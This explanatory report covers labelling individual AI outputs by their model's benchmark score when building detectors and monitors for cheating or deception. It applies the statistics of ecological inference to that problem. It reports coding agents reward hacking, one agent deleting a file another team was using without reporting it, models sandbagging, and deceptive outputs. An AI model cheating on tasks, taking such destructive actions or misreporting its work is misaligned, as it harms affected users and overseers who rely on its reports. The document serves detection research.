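# Using model-level scores as labels for individual outputs in AI safety evaluation

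## What it means to label an output by its model's score

AI safety benchmarks are standard tests of how often a language model does something that its developers or users do not want, such as explaining how to make a weapon, lying, or cheating on a task. The result is usually a model-level score, which is one number for the whole model, either its rate of bad responses or its place in a ranking. A detector instead estimates whether a single response, or a single run of an AI agent through a task, is deceptive, unsafe or dishonest. Building and testing a detector normally requires per-response labels, which are judgments that somebody has made about each example, such as "this run cheated". Labeling an output by its model's score means using that score as the label for everything the model wrote, instead of judging each output.

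Suppose a company runs coding agents and wants a detector that flags the runs in which an agent cheated. It has thousands of stored runs from several models, but nobody has read them. It does have cheating rates from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) ranks Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash last, at 62.8%. An easy approach is to label every stored run by Gemini 3.8 Flash as cheating and every run by GPT-6.2 Astra as honest, then train a classifier to distinguish the two groups.

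Suppose the company trains on 1,000 runs from each model, and the published rates hold for them. Then 372 honest runs are labeled "cheating" and 8 cheating runs are labeled "honest". The label error, meaning the share of responses with the wrong label, is 380 in 2,000, or 19%, and this is the most favorable pair in the table. If Gemini 4 Hydrogen replaces Gemini 3.8 Flash, 814 of the 1,000 runs labeled "cheating" are honest, and the label error rises to 41%.

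### What the score averages over

Every rate is calculated from verdicts on single runs. Faisal reports that in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, and the scenarios span 11 environments. The final percentage averages the verdicts across repeats and tasks, including any the grader got wrong.

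Averaging over tasks hides where the bad runs are. A model with a score of 20% may cheat in every run of 5 scenarios and never in the other 20, or it may cheat in one run out of five in every scenario. The difference may not matter much to somebody choosing a model, but it matters a great deal to somebody labelling runs, because the scenario determines the label in the first case and labelling requires reading the run in the second.

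The rate depends on the prompts as well as the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that, across 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% as the instructions against it grew harsher. Four models, however, cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt, so changing the prompt can change how models rank as well as their rates. Other agents' behavior also affects the rate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on agents that could see their teammates' work. In the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. A team that applies a benchmark rate to its own logs is assuming that its prompts and its agents' surroundings resemble the benchmark's, which is a strong assumption given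 these results.

A model's score also depends on the grader. *ForeSight* (2026), a paper on monitoring models for harmful output, used three judge models to label every response. On 550 responses by the open model Llama 3.1 8B to the HarmEval test, all three judges labeled 159 harmful and 269 harmless, and they split on the remaining 122. The model's harmfulness rate is therefore 29% if all three judges must agree that a response is harmful, 40% by majority vote, and 51% if one judge is enough. A published score shows only one of these numbers. Per-response labels also depend on the grader, but they make the disputed cases visible, and *ForeSight* keeps only responses with unanimous labels for its main experiments. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), which also uses three models as judges, the automatic labels agreed with human ones at a rate of 0.84 on a sample of 200 responses. Here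 and later, "correct label" means the best available judgment on the response itself.

A percentage also leaves out how severe each failure was. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) rely mainly or only on the proportion of binary outcomes, such as harmful or harmless. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Yu and colleagues also fault benchmarks for typically lacking confidence intervals. Gray Swan does report intervals, but they are wide. Faisal cites a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%.

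### The tools that need labels

Several kinds of classifier can end up using these labels. A monitor is a detector that runs on a model during training or use. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that takes as input the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word) instead of its text. A reward model scores responses to help train another model, and developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which one is marked as preferred.

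The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC can overstate how well a detector works when the test set mixes several models. In the 2,000 runs above, a detector that has learned only to recognize which model wrote the run (the source model) would score every Gemini 3.8 Flash run 1 and every GPT-6.2 Astra run 0. Its AUROC would be 1 against the company's own labels. Against correct labels, its pooled AUROC would still be 0.86, because nearly all the cheating runs come from one model and most of the honest runs come from the other. Its within-model AUROC, computed on the runs of either model alone, would be 0.5, because it can't distinguish a model's cheating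 runs from its honest ones.

### Four forms of group label

A group label is any label that a response gets because of where it came from, without anyone looking at the response. In safety work it can take four forms.

- *Hard label.* Every output of the worse model is "unsafe" and every output of the better one "safe": all of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs become cheating runs.
- *Soft label.* Every output gets its model's rate as a numerical target: 0.628 for each Gemini 3.8 Flash run, 0.008 for each GPT-6.2 Astra run.
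- *Rank label.* Two models answer the same prompt, and the answer of the higher-ranked model becomes the "preferred" one.
- *Condition label.* Every output that a model wrote under an instruction to deceive, or after researchers had trained it to misbehave, is "deceptive".

Soft labels have the right average and, unlike hard labels, don't imply certainty about any single run. But each run either is a cheat or isn't, and every run from a given model gets the same soft label, such as 62.8%, so the labels can't separate that model's good runs from its bad ones. A condition label records how the researchers instructed or trained the model, not a measured rate. It is wrong for any run in which the model ignores the instruction or the training doesn't take effect.

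Published projects already use rank labels. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) build preference pairs in which the "chosen" answer always comes from the larger of two models. They call this rule noisy because the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly released language model, describes training on such pairs together with pairs judged by a GPT model. Both projects aimed for general quality more than safety, and they ranked the models by size, not by a safety leaderboard.

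Condition labels are common in research on deception probes, and Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) provide a clear example for cheating in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They fine-tuned two versions of the same model, one on ordinary instructions (the "control") and one on examples of reward hacking, which means gaming the scoring rule without doing the task. They then trained linear classifiers to tell the two versions' activations apart. During training, an activation was labeled "hack" if the hack version produced it, regardless of what the answer was like. For testing, they instead used GPT-4o's judgments of individual answers. The training labels are the closest known case to hard labels, although they depend on the data each version was fine-tuned on, not on a benchmark score.

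No published safety pipeline is known to train a detector on hard or soft labels taken from benchmark rates, though the temptation to do so is obvious. Companies keep most of their training pipelines private, so the lack of papers is only weak evidence that teams don't do this.

MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, is a borderline case because it grades each response before computing a score for the model. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that MASK's designers framed it as a measure of a model's propensity to lie, not necessarily as a source of labels for single instances, but that at least one later paper has used it to evaluate deception detection. These labels are based on each response, but grades accurate enough to average may not be accurate enough to use individually.

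The same problem arises between a response and its tokens (words or pieces of words). *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes building a token-by-token filter from safety labels for whole responses. Its developers looked for the point where the text turns unsafe, rather than copying "unsafe" onto every token. They had several models continue the response from each point and checked the continuations, and they asked a judge model about the text so far. A token and all later ones inherit the response's label only if both tests agree on that token. *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the distinction between models and responses explicit. It trains its detector on individual aligned and misaligned responses, and contrasts this with earlier work on telling aligned *models* from misaligned ones.

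### Why teams reach for group labels

The most obvious reason to label outputs by their model's score is cost. The preference data that Geng and colleagues set out to simplify required about $10,000 of GPT-4o annotation, while a rule based on model size costs nothing. Agent runs are even harder to label individually, because a run can be long and the cheating may be a single command in the middle of it. Kouremetis's study is based on 1,518 individually audited runs, which works out to one for each combination of model, task and prompt. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported from its own evaluation logs, but warns that its search tool may have missed some.

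For deception, money alone would not produce reliable labels, because researchers do not agree on what the correct label is. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome, and they argue that the field lacks examples it can label with confidence. One of their cases comes from MASK. The prompt casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility after a possible breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, but wrote its answer like a short story, with stage directions ("I snap to attention"). MASK's procedure would mark this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scene was real, so it may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

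Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, is no easier to label. A wrong answer from a model that is hiding its ability can look the same as one from a model that lacks it. If cheating is any guide, asking the model does not settle the question either. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half of the time. A researcher who instructs a model to lie or underperform can label outputs by that condition with certainty, but the label does not establish whether a particular output is a lie or a deliberate failure.

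Research on human lying has faced this problem for longer. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a review of software that judges from people's words whether they are lying, counts 75 reports, about 26% of those it covers, that inferred who was lying from plausible or unreliable ad hoc criteria. It also estimates that accuracy is 5.7 percentage points higher where nobody could verify the truth. One possible explanation in the review is that assigning people to lie or tell the truth separates the two classes more cleanly. If so, a detector may do well on assigned lies for reasons that will not help it detect the lies people choose to tell.

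Sometimes evaluators have no examples of the behavior to label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes for truth, recommends training on a mixture that includes known deceptive examples, but notes that there may be none for a model nobody has yet caught deceiving. Sometimes labels exist but outsiders can't access them. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and Faisal describes the data Gray Swan releases as broken down by model and by environment, so outside teams still get averages. Other benchmarks publish labels for individual responses, so evaluators don't need to guess them from the model's score. For example, AIMS's *XSTest* page, from a Stanford group, gives a verdict on each of 36,450 responses from 81 models to 450 prompts, which test whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

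### Uses of a score that are sound

A model's score can still be used to answer questions about models. A company deciding which agent to deploy wants to know how often each one cheats, and Gray Swan's table gives those rates, within its error bars. Researchers can also compare one model-level number with another. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) compares a measurement of each model's activations with the rate at which the model complies with harmful requests, and finds a correlation of −0.546 across 14 models. Both quantities describe whole models, and so does the conclusion. The problem arises when a result about a group is used to draw conclusions about its members. Statisticians have distrusted that inference since the sociologist William Robinson showed in 1950 that a correlation between group averages can even have the opposite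 sign to the correlation among individuals.

AISI takes the safer direction by labeling outputs before it scores models. Its monitor, a language model that reads the full record of a run, labels whole runs and single actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had found by hand. It then computed a cheating rate for each model, which it presents as a lower bound.

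A model's score can serve as the prior probability that one of its runs involved cheating, before anyone has looked at the run. Suppose a run contains a suspicious command that is 20 times as likely in a cheating run as in an honest one. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the probability of cheating rises from 62.8% to 97%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it rises from 0.8% to 14%, so a person should probably read the run before concluding that the model cheated. Estimating the factor of 20 requires runs that people have labelled individually.

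## What statistics says about inferring individuals from group averages

Before mass surveys became common, researchers who studied voting, crime or schooling often had only census tables and election returns, with one figure for each state or district. They correlated those figures and treated the results as facts about individuals. In 1950, Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* showed that this can be badly wrong. Statisticians have since worked out what researchers can infer about a group's members from its averages, and what they must assume to infer more. Most of their examples involve voters and census areas, but the same algebra applies if models replace districts and runs that cheat replace votes.

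### Robinson's correlations

The 1930 US census recorded race, birthplace and literacy for about 97 million people aged ten and over. Robinson used it to calculate two kinds of correlation. An individual correlation is calculated across people and shows, for example, whether Black people were more often illiterate than white people. An ecological correlation is calculated across areas and shows whether areas with a larger share of Black residents also had a larger share of illiterate residents.

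| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | 9 census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The correlation between race and illiteracy is almost four times as strong across states as across individuals, and the correlation between birthplace and illiteracy reverses direction. About 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the country, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Both can be true if immigrants were less literate than their neighbors but tended to live where illiteracy was low.

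The census figures for New England show why the ecological and individual correlations can differ. The region had 76,000 Black residents and 6,626,000 white ones, and 244,000 of its residents were illiterate. An ecological correlation uses only these totals. The individual correlation depends on how many of the 244,000 were Black, which could be any number from none to 76,000 given the totals alone. The census counted about 4,000 illiterate Black residents. A benchmark score is a similar total, because it shows how many of a model's runs involved cheating but not which ones.

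Robinson also derived the exact relation between the correlations, which can be rearranged as

r = η_X η_Y r_E + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_W

Here r is the individual correlation, r_E is the ecological correlation, and r_W is the average correlation among people within the same area. The two η terms measure how strongly each property clusters by area, from 0 (every area has the same share) to 1 (people within each area are all alike on that property). If clustering is weak, r_E contributes little to r, so the correlation can be very high between areas but low between people.

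Merging areas into larger ones usually raises the ecological correlation. In the table, for example, it is higher for divisions than for states. AI safety teams compare a few dozen models at most, and sometimes group them further by developer, so a high correlation between model averages is weak evidence that the same relation holds across individual responses.

Robinson concluded that ecological correlations cannot stand in for individual ones. According to *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods*, this result and the spread of surveys led to what the political scientists Achen and Shively called a "collapse of aggregate data analysis". This happened even though the statistician Leo Goodman set out conditions for avoiding the error only a few years after Robinson's result.

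### The opposite mistake

Using individual data alone can also mislead. In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalyzed the 1930 census using a multilevel model, which simultaneously estimates the effects of a person's own characteristics and of the state they live in. They added a variable for whether each state had Jim Crow laws segregating its schools.

The racial and immigrant makeup of the states did not explain the large differences in illiteracy between them. Once the model allowed for those differences, the individual associations weakened considerably. The school laws had strong effects on illiteracy, strongest for Black residents. Subramanian and colleagues call ignoring such context an "individualistic fallacy." In a Harvard Medical School account of the work, Subramanian describes Robinson's calculations as "flawless" but objects to later researchers'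 conclusion from them that only individual data are worth analyzing.

The same objection applies to a detector trained on good per-response labels from several models. Deleting a file might be a sign of cheating in one model's runs and routine tidying in another's, and a detector that ignores the source model would average the two. So it makes sense to record which model wrote each response and to use that model's score as a prior. This doesn't justify group labels, though, because the multilevel analysis worked only with census counts of illiterate people by race within each state, and a model's score has no such breakdown.

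### How much of the cheating lies between models

How much a score can reveal about single runs depends on how far apart the models are. Besides the cheating rates already used, 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gray Swan gives 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, and Faisal reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Let Y be 1 for a run that cheats and 0 for one that doesn't, and let p be the rate of the model that produced the run. The variance of Y then splits into two parts:

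Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

The first term is the variance between models. The second is the average variance within models. A model's variance is largest if it cheats half the time and zero if it always or never cheats. With equal numbers of runs from the five models, the overall cheating rate is 25.3% and the total variance is 0.189, with 0.068 between models and 0.121 within them. The source model therefore accounts for about 36% of the variance, which is the most that a predictor using only the source model can explain.

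The 36% comes almost entirely from the gap between the three low scores and the two high ones. Among the best three models, the share is only about 2%. It is 1.4% between Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are 12 points apart, and only 44% even for the most extreme pair, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of the 2% among the best three may also be noise. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same score, and the interval around Claude Opus 5.5's covers nearly the whole distance between the first and third of these models.

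Hard labels are correspondingly only a little more accurate than labeling every run honest. The label "cheating" is wrong for 37.2% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs and would be wrong for 49.1% of Grok 4.7's. If the other three models' runs are all labeled honest, the label error over the five models is 20%. Labeling every run honest, which requires no benchmark, would give an error of 25%.

Variation within a model consists of differences between scenarios and differences among outputs in the same scenario. The between-scenario share ranges from zero, if the model cheats equally often in every scenario, to 100%, if it always cheats in some scenarios and never in the others.

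### Bounds that need no assumptions

Suppose a script can check every run for some feature, such as whether the agent edited a test file. Let x be the share of a model's runs that have the feature, b₁ the cheating rate among those runs, and b₀ the rate among the rest. Then the model's overall rate must be

p = x·b₁ + (1 − x)·b₀

This is the accounting identity. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) uses it as the starting point for comparing the field's methods. The identity holds exactly for any group, but each model gives only one equation with two unknowns, b₁ and b₀.

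In 1953 Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis pointed out that the equation still rules some values out, because a rate can't be below 0 or above 1. The cheating rate among runs with the feature must lie between

max(0, (p − (1 − x)) / x) and min(1, p / x)

Gemini 3.8 Flash has a published cheating rate of 62.8%. If a feature appears in 70% of its runs, the model cheated in between 47% and 90% of the runs with that feature. The lower limit assumes that it cheated in all of the other 30%, which leaves 32.8 percentage points for the runs with the feature. The upper limit assumes that it cheated in none of the others, so the runs with the feature account for all 62.8 points. The table gives the limits for all five models, assuming that the published rates hold for the team's own runs.

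| Model | Score | Possible cheating rate with the feature (70% of runs) | Possible cheating rate without it (30% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0–1.1% | 0–2.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 0–5.9% | 0–13.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0–11.4% | 0–26.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 30–73% | 0–100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 47–90% | 0–100% |

We can therefore infer a lot about a single output from a score close to 0 or 1, but little from a middling score. A model that cheated in 99.2% of its runs would give limits as tight as those for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is at the other end of the scale. But no model in Gray Swan's table has a cheating rate near 99.2%, so a team that labels runs by model score can get a fairly clean set of honest runs but no clean set of cheating runs.

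Low scores are also much less informative about a model's unusual runs than about its typical ones. Given GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate, if a feature appears in 5% of its runs, up to 16% of those runs could be cheating. If the feature appears in 0.8% of runs or fewer, the rate among them could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the model's score can't be used to tell whether the feature is a perfect marker of cheating or unrelated to it. Unfortunately, a good detector of cheating in a mostly honest model has to rely on such rare features.

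Pooling the models does not help much. If the feature appears in 70% of each model's runs, the cheating rate across all five is between 15% and 36% for runs with the feature and between 0 and 49% for runs without it. These ranges overlap, so the team can't tell whether cheating is more or less likely in runs with the feature. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026) write in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* that such bounds are often too wide in practice and that the intervals for different categories almost always overlap. The ranges also overlap in Robinson's New England figures. The totals limit illiteracy among white residents to between 2.5% and 3.7%, because white residents were nearly the whole population, but allow any rate from 0 to 100% among Black residents.

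### Goodman's regression

Estimating a single number instead of a range requires an assumption about how the groups resemble each other. In 1953 Goodman proposed fitting a straight line to the groups, with the share of members in some category on the horizontal axis and the average outcome on the vertical axis. The line's value at 100% is the estimated average outcome for that category, and its value at 0% is the estimate for everyone else.

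The method is right on average if b₁ and b₀ don't vary systematically with x or with the size of the group. Kuriwaki and McCartan call this condition "coarsening completely at random". For AI models, it would mean that the average rate of cheating in runs with the feature is the same whether the feature is common or rare in a model's runs. Goodman himself warned against assuming that such rates are constant.

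Kuriwaki and McCartan use the 1968 US presidential election, in which George Wallace ran as a segregationist, to show how Goodman's method fails. Counties with more Black residents gave Wallace fewer votes in South Carolina but more in North Carolina, where a line fitted to the counties implies that Black voters favored him. But in a survey of voters in the former Confederate states, 0.3% of Black respondents reported voting for him. The line is wrong because white voters supported Wallace more strongly where more of their neighbors were Black, and the method assumes no such variation.

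Something similar happens when a feature reflects a model's style. Suppose that ending a run with a long summary has nothing to do with cheating, but GPT-6.2 Astra does it in 10% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90%. A regression line through the two models' summary and cheating rates gives an estimated cheating rate of 71% for runs with a summary and −7% for runs without one. A negative rate is impossible, and Kuriwaki and McCartan treat estimates outside the bounds as a sign that the assumption is probably false, at least when there are many groups. If both models have the same number of runs, the true rates across both are 57% with a summary and 7% without, because most of the summaries come from the model that cheats more. The regression therefore overstates the gap, at 78 percentage points instead of 50. Even the true gap doesn't help identify which Gemini runs involved cheating,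 because within each model the cheating rate is the same with or without a summary.

Goodman's regression assumes that rates depend on people's category and not on their area. In 1991 the statistician David Freedman and colleagues proposed the reverse, the neighborhood model, in which everyone in an area has the same rate whatever their category. The soft label applies this assumption to AI by giving every output from a model the same rate, whatever its features. This gives the right answer for the long summaries because, in that example, length is unrelated to cheating within each model. For a feature that does indicate cheating, it would hide the relationship. Either assumption can be badly wrong, and the averages alone seldom show which is closer to the truth.

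### King's method and its critics

The political scientist Gary King combined the regression with the bounds in a 1997 book, *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*. For each group, the accounting identity restricts b₁ and b₀ to a line. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and the 70% feature, that line is 0.7·b₁ + 0.3·b₀ = 0.628. King assumes that the pairs for all the groups come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that no rate falls below 0 or above 1. Fitting that distribution to all the groups shows which part of each line is most plausible. This gives an estimate for every group that is always within the bounds.

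Kuriwaki and McCartan count more than twenty sets of authors who have proposed methods or adjustments since the book was published. Experts in US voting-rights cases regularly use such techniques to estimate how racial groups vote.

The main criticism of King's method is that it needs the same condition as Goodman's. It assumes that every group's pair comes from the same distribution regardless of x, which means b₁ and b₀ can't depend on x. Critics including Douglas Rivers (1998) and Jeffrey Lewis (2001) made this point, and Kuriwaki and McCartan confirm it algebraically. Lewis accepted the word "solution" only in the narrow sense that, if the assumptions hold, the method gives more efficient estimates than ordinary regression and adds estimates for each group. These gains are real because the bounds contain information that ordinary regression ignores. But the method doesn't correct the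 error when groups differ in ways related to their composition, as the counties of North Carolina did and as AI models surely do.

### When the averages are enough

McCartan and Kuriwaki set out weaker conditions under which the averages do determine the answer. The main one, "coarsening at random", allows groups to differ, but among groups with the same measured background variables Z, the expected values of b₁ and b₀ must not depend on x or on group size. For AI models, Z might include the developer, the model's size and the amount of reinforcement learning in its training.

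If the condition holds, estimation takes three steps. The researcher first fits a regression that predicts each group's average outcome from its composition and background variables. The researcher then uses the regression to predict the average outcome for an imaginary version of each group in which every member belongs to the category of interest. Finally, the researcher averages these predictions, weighting each by the number of members of the category the group really has. The accounting identity makes the relation between composition and average outcome linear once the background variables are fixed. Only the effect of the background variables can take an unknown shape, and McCartan and Kuriwaki estimate it with flexible machine-learning methods.

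They also give a stricter version of the condition that is easier to judge, because it concerns individuals:

E[Y | group, X, Z] = E[Y | X, Z]

In words, the assumption is that once the individual's category X and the group's background Z are known, knowing the group adds nothing to the prediction. This is hard to believe for a single suspicious command. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash may both edit test files, one usually because the task calls for it and the other to fake a pass. Developer and size probably would not capture that difference.

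Adding background variables makes the condition more plausible but leaves less of the variation that the regression needs. In the Wallace example, Kuriwaki and McCartan consider controlling for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. White voters in counties with similar histories of slavery may well have behaved alike, but the 1860 share predicts the present Black share so closely that the estimate would become highly unstable. With 20 models, controlling for a few background variables could also make the estimate highly unstable.

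A simulation by Kuriwaki and McCartan shows how fragile these estimates are with few groups. They generated 20 artificial precincts that satisfied Goodman's assumption, as many precincts as there are models in Gray Swan's cheating table. The true rate was 0.508, the regression gave 0.509 and King's method gave 0.511. Then they added one precinct with an unusual composition and unusual voters. The true rate rose only to 0.53, but the regression was off by more than 40 percentage points, and King's method was not much better. Controlling for a variable that marked the odd precinct brought the estimate back to 0.51, but in practice an analyst would have to know which variable to control for.

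Researchers can't verify the condition directly, because it concerns rates that nobody has observed. McCartan and Kuriwaki offer a statistical test but warn that it has limited power, and they recommend a sensitivity analysis instead. In this analysis, researchers calculate how large the error could be if an unmeasured variable were related to both composition and outcome with a given strength, and they use the measured variables to judge what strength is realistic. In the Wallace data, omitting each county's state could shift the estimated difference between white and non-white voters by nearly 1, on a scale from −1 to 1.

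### Tests against known answers

Kuriwaki and McCartan tested the methods on two datasets for which individual answers are available. One is North Carolina's public voter file, which records the race and party registration of about 5.1 million people in 2,465 precincts. In that file, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters are registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. All the methods tested overstated the gap. King's method, using only the precinct averages, estimated it at 72 points. The regression and King's method also gave narrow confidence intervals for white voters that missed the true values. Adding precinct-level data on income, education, age and distance from a city cut the error by 6 points.

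This is partly because Black voters in mostly Black precincts are more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts influence the fitted line most. The error in the long-summary example is in the same direction. If models that show a feature more often are also worse in other respects, a detector built from averages will give the feature too much weight.

The other dataset consists of anonymous ballot records from 63 congressional districts in 2020, which show how often people split their tickets by voting for one party's presidential candidate and the other party's House candidate. The methods tended to underestimate ticket splitting. In part of one Wisconsin district, 16% of Biden voters chose the Republican House candidate, but the regression estimated 9%. It also implied that 102% of Trump voters chose him. Ticket splitters are rarest in the most lopsided precincts, which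 again have the most influence on the regression line.

The North Carolina analysis had more favorable conditions than AI safety evaluation does. It had more than 100 times as many groups as Gray Swan has models, and its outcome, party registration, was free of grading error. Its estimates were biased despite the large number of groups. Politics may have forms of sorting that AI models lack, so we can't assume the errors would be the same size for AI models.

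### When each response is visible

In the classic problem, researchers have only averages for both the category and the outcome, so they don't know which residents are Black or which voted for Wallace. A safety team with stored runs has more information, because it can read every response and measure any feature of it. The team has only an average for the outcome, which is whether the run cheated. Kuriwaki and McCartan mention this case at the end of their paper as a direction for future research.

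Because the team can see each response, it can count features exactly, including combinations such as "edited a test file and then reported success", and can choose features that are likely to mean the same thing in every model. It can also summarize the responses into background variables for each model, as McCartan and Kuriwaki suggest doing with individual data on voters' age and sex.

But the bounds do not change. The calculation for Gemini 3.8 Flash already assumed that the team knew exactly which 70% of runs had the feature, and the cheating rate among those runs could still be anywhere from 47% to 90%. The team still does not know how the feature relates to cheating within a model, and reading the runs cannot show this unless somebody also judges whether the model cheated in each one.

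The number of averages also limits how many coefficients a regression can estimate. With one average for each of 20 models, an ordinary regression can estimate at most 20 coefficients, whereas a linear probe on a large model's activations has thousands. Splitting Gray Swan's data by environment could give 220 averages if every model ran in all 11 environments, but each average would be based on fewer runs and therefore be noisier.

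One possible solution is to include more detail in X. If X is the full record of a run, and the record is enough to determine whether the agent cheated, then knowing the source model adds nothing and the individual-level condition holds almost automatically. (It might not hold for deception, since the correct label can depend on what the model believed, which the text may not reveal.) But when X is this detailed, almost every run has a unique X, and no average isolates the effect of any one run. The method therefore depends on how the classifier generalizes from one run to similar ones. Computer scientists study this problem as learning from label proportions, which means training a classifier for individual items when only the share of positives in each group is known.

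## When a per-response classifier can be learned from model-level rates

In principle, a team can train a good detector of unsafe responses without anyone judging individual responses. Two models with different unsafe rates are enough, provided that unsafe responses look alike whichever model wrote them, and safe responses do too. The models then differ only in how often they write each kind, so any difference between their outputs is evidence about safety. This is the best theoretical argument for labeling responses by their source model, but it fails if the models differ in any other way that a classifier can detect.

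### Why telling two models apart can be enough

Call the models A and B, with unsafe rates a and b, where a is greater than b. Let x be everything the classifier sees of a response. Let u(x) be the probability that an unsafe response looks like x, and s(x) the probability that a safe one does. Under the assumption, u and s are the same for both models, so each model's output is a mixture of the two:

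p_A(x) = a·u(x) + (1 − a)·s(x)

p_B(x) = b·u(x) + (1 − b)·s(x)

By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best way to separate unsafe responses from safe ones is to rank them by the likelihood ratio L = u(x)/s(x). By the same lemma, the best classifier of "which model wrote this" ranks responses by p_A(x)/p_B(x). Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by s(x) gives

p_A(x)/p_B(x) = (a·L + 1 − a) / (b·L + 1 − b)

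The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to L is (a − b)/(b·L + 1 − b)², which is positive because a is greater than b. The ratio therefore increases with L, so the two classifiers rank any set of responses in the same order.

Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler gave this proof for particle physics in *Classification without labels* (2017) and noted that a version of the theorem had already appeared in work on noisy labels. Training doesn't use the values of a and b, so the team needs to know only which model is worse.

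A classifier trained to identify the source model ranks the responses correctly, but its scores need converting into probabilities of cheating. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in 62.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. In a pool of 1,000 runs from each, 372 of the 1,364 honest runs come from Gemini, so the best source classifier gives a run that is certainly honest a 27% chance of being Gemini's. A score of 50% corresponds to a 32% chance of cheating.

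To choose a cutoff, Metodiev and colleagues count how many responses from each group exceed it and solve two equations. Suppose a detector flags 50% of Gemini's runs and 3% of GPT's. If it catches a share c of cheating runs and wrongly flags a share f of honest ones, then 0.628·c + 0.372·f = 0.50 and 0.008·c + 0.992·f = 0.03. The detector therefore catches 78% of the cheating runs and wrongly flags 2.4% of the honest ones.

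Soft labels, which set each run's target to its model's rate, lead to the same ranking. A classifier that minimizes squared error predicts the average target among responses that look like x. With two models, A and B, whose rates are a and b with a > b, that average is b + (a − b)·P(A | x), which increases with the probability that A wrote the response.

### Reading an AUROC against model labels

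The same assumption connects a detector's true AUROC, T, with the AUROC that a team measures when its only labels are the names of the models. Draw one response at random from A and one from B. The measured AUROC is the probability that the detector gives A's response the higher score, and it depends on what the two responses are:

- A's is unsafe and B's is safe, with probability a(1 − b). A's scores higher with probability T.
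- A's is safe and B's is unsafe, with probability (1 − a)b. A's scores higher with probability 1 − T.
- Both are unsafe or both are safe, with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). They come from the same distribution, so A's scores higher half the time.

Now write T as ½ + t. The halves add up to ½, because the probabilities of the cases add up to 1. The terms in t add up to [a(1 − b) − (1 − a)b]·t, which simplifies to (a − b)·t. Therefore

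measured AUROC = ½ + (a − b)(T − ½)

*Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) gives an equivalent identity in terms of losses. With rates of 62.8% and 0.8%, a perfect detector scores only 0.81 against model labels, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.75. Sampling error aside, a score above 0.81 means either that the detector is responding to some difference between the two models other than cheating, or that the published rates don't match those in the team's runs.

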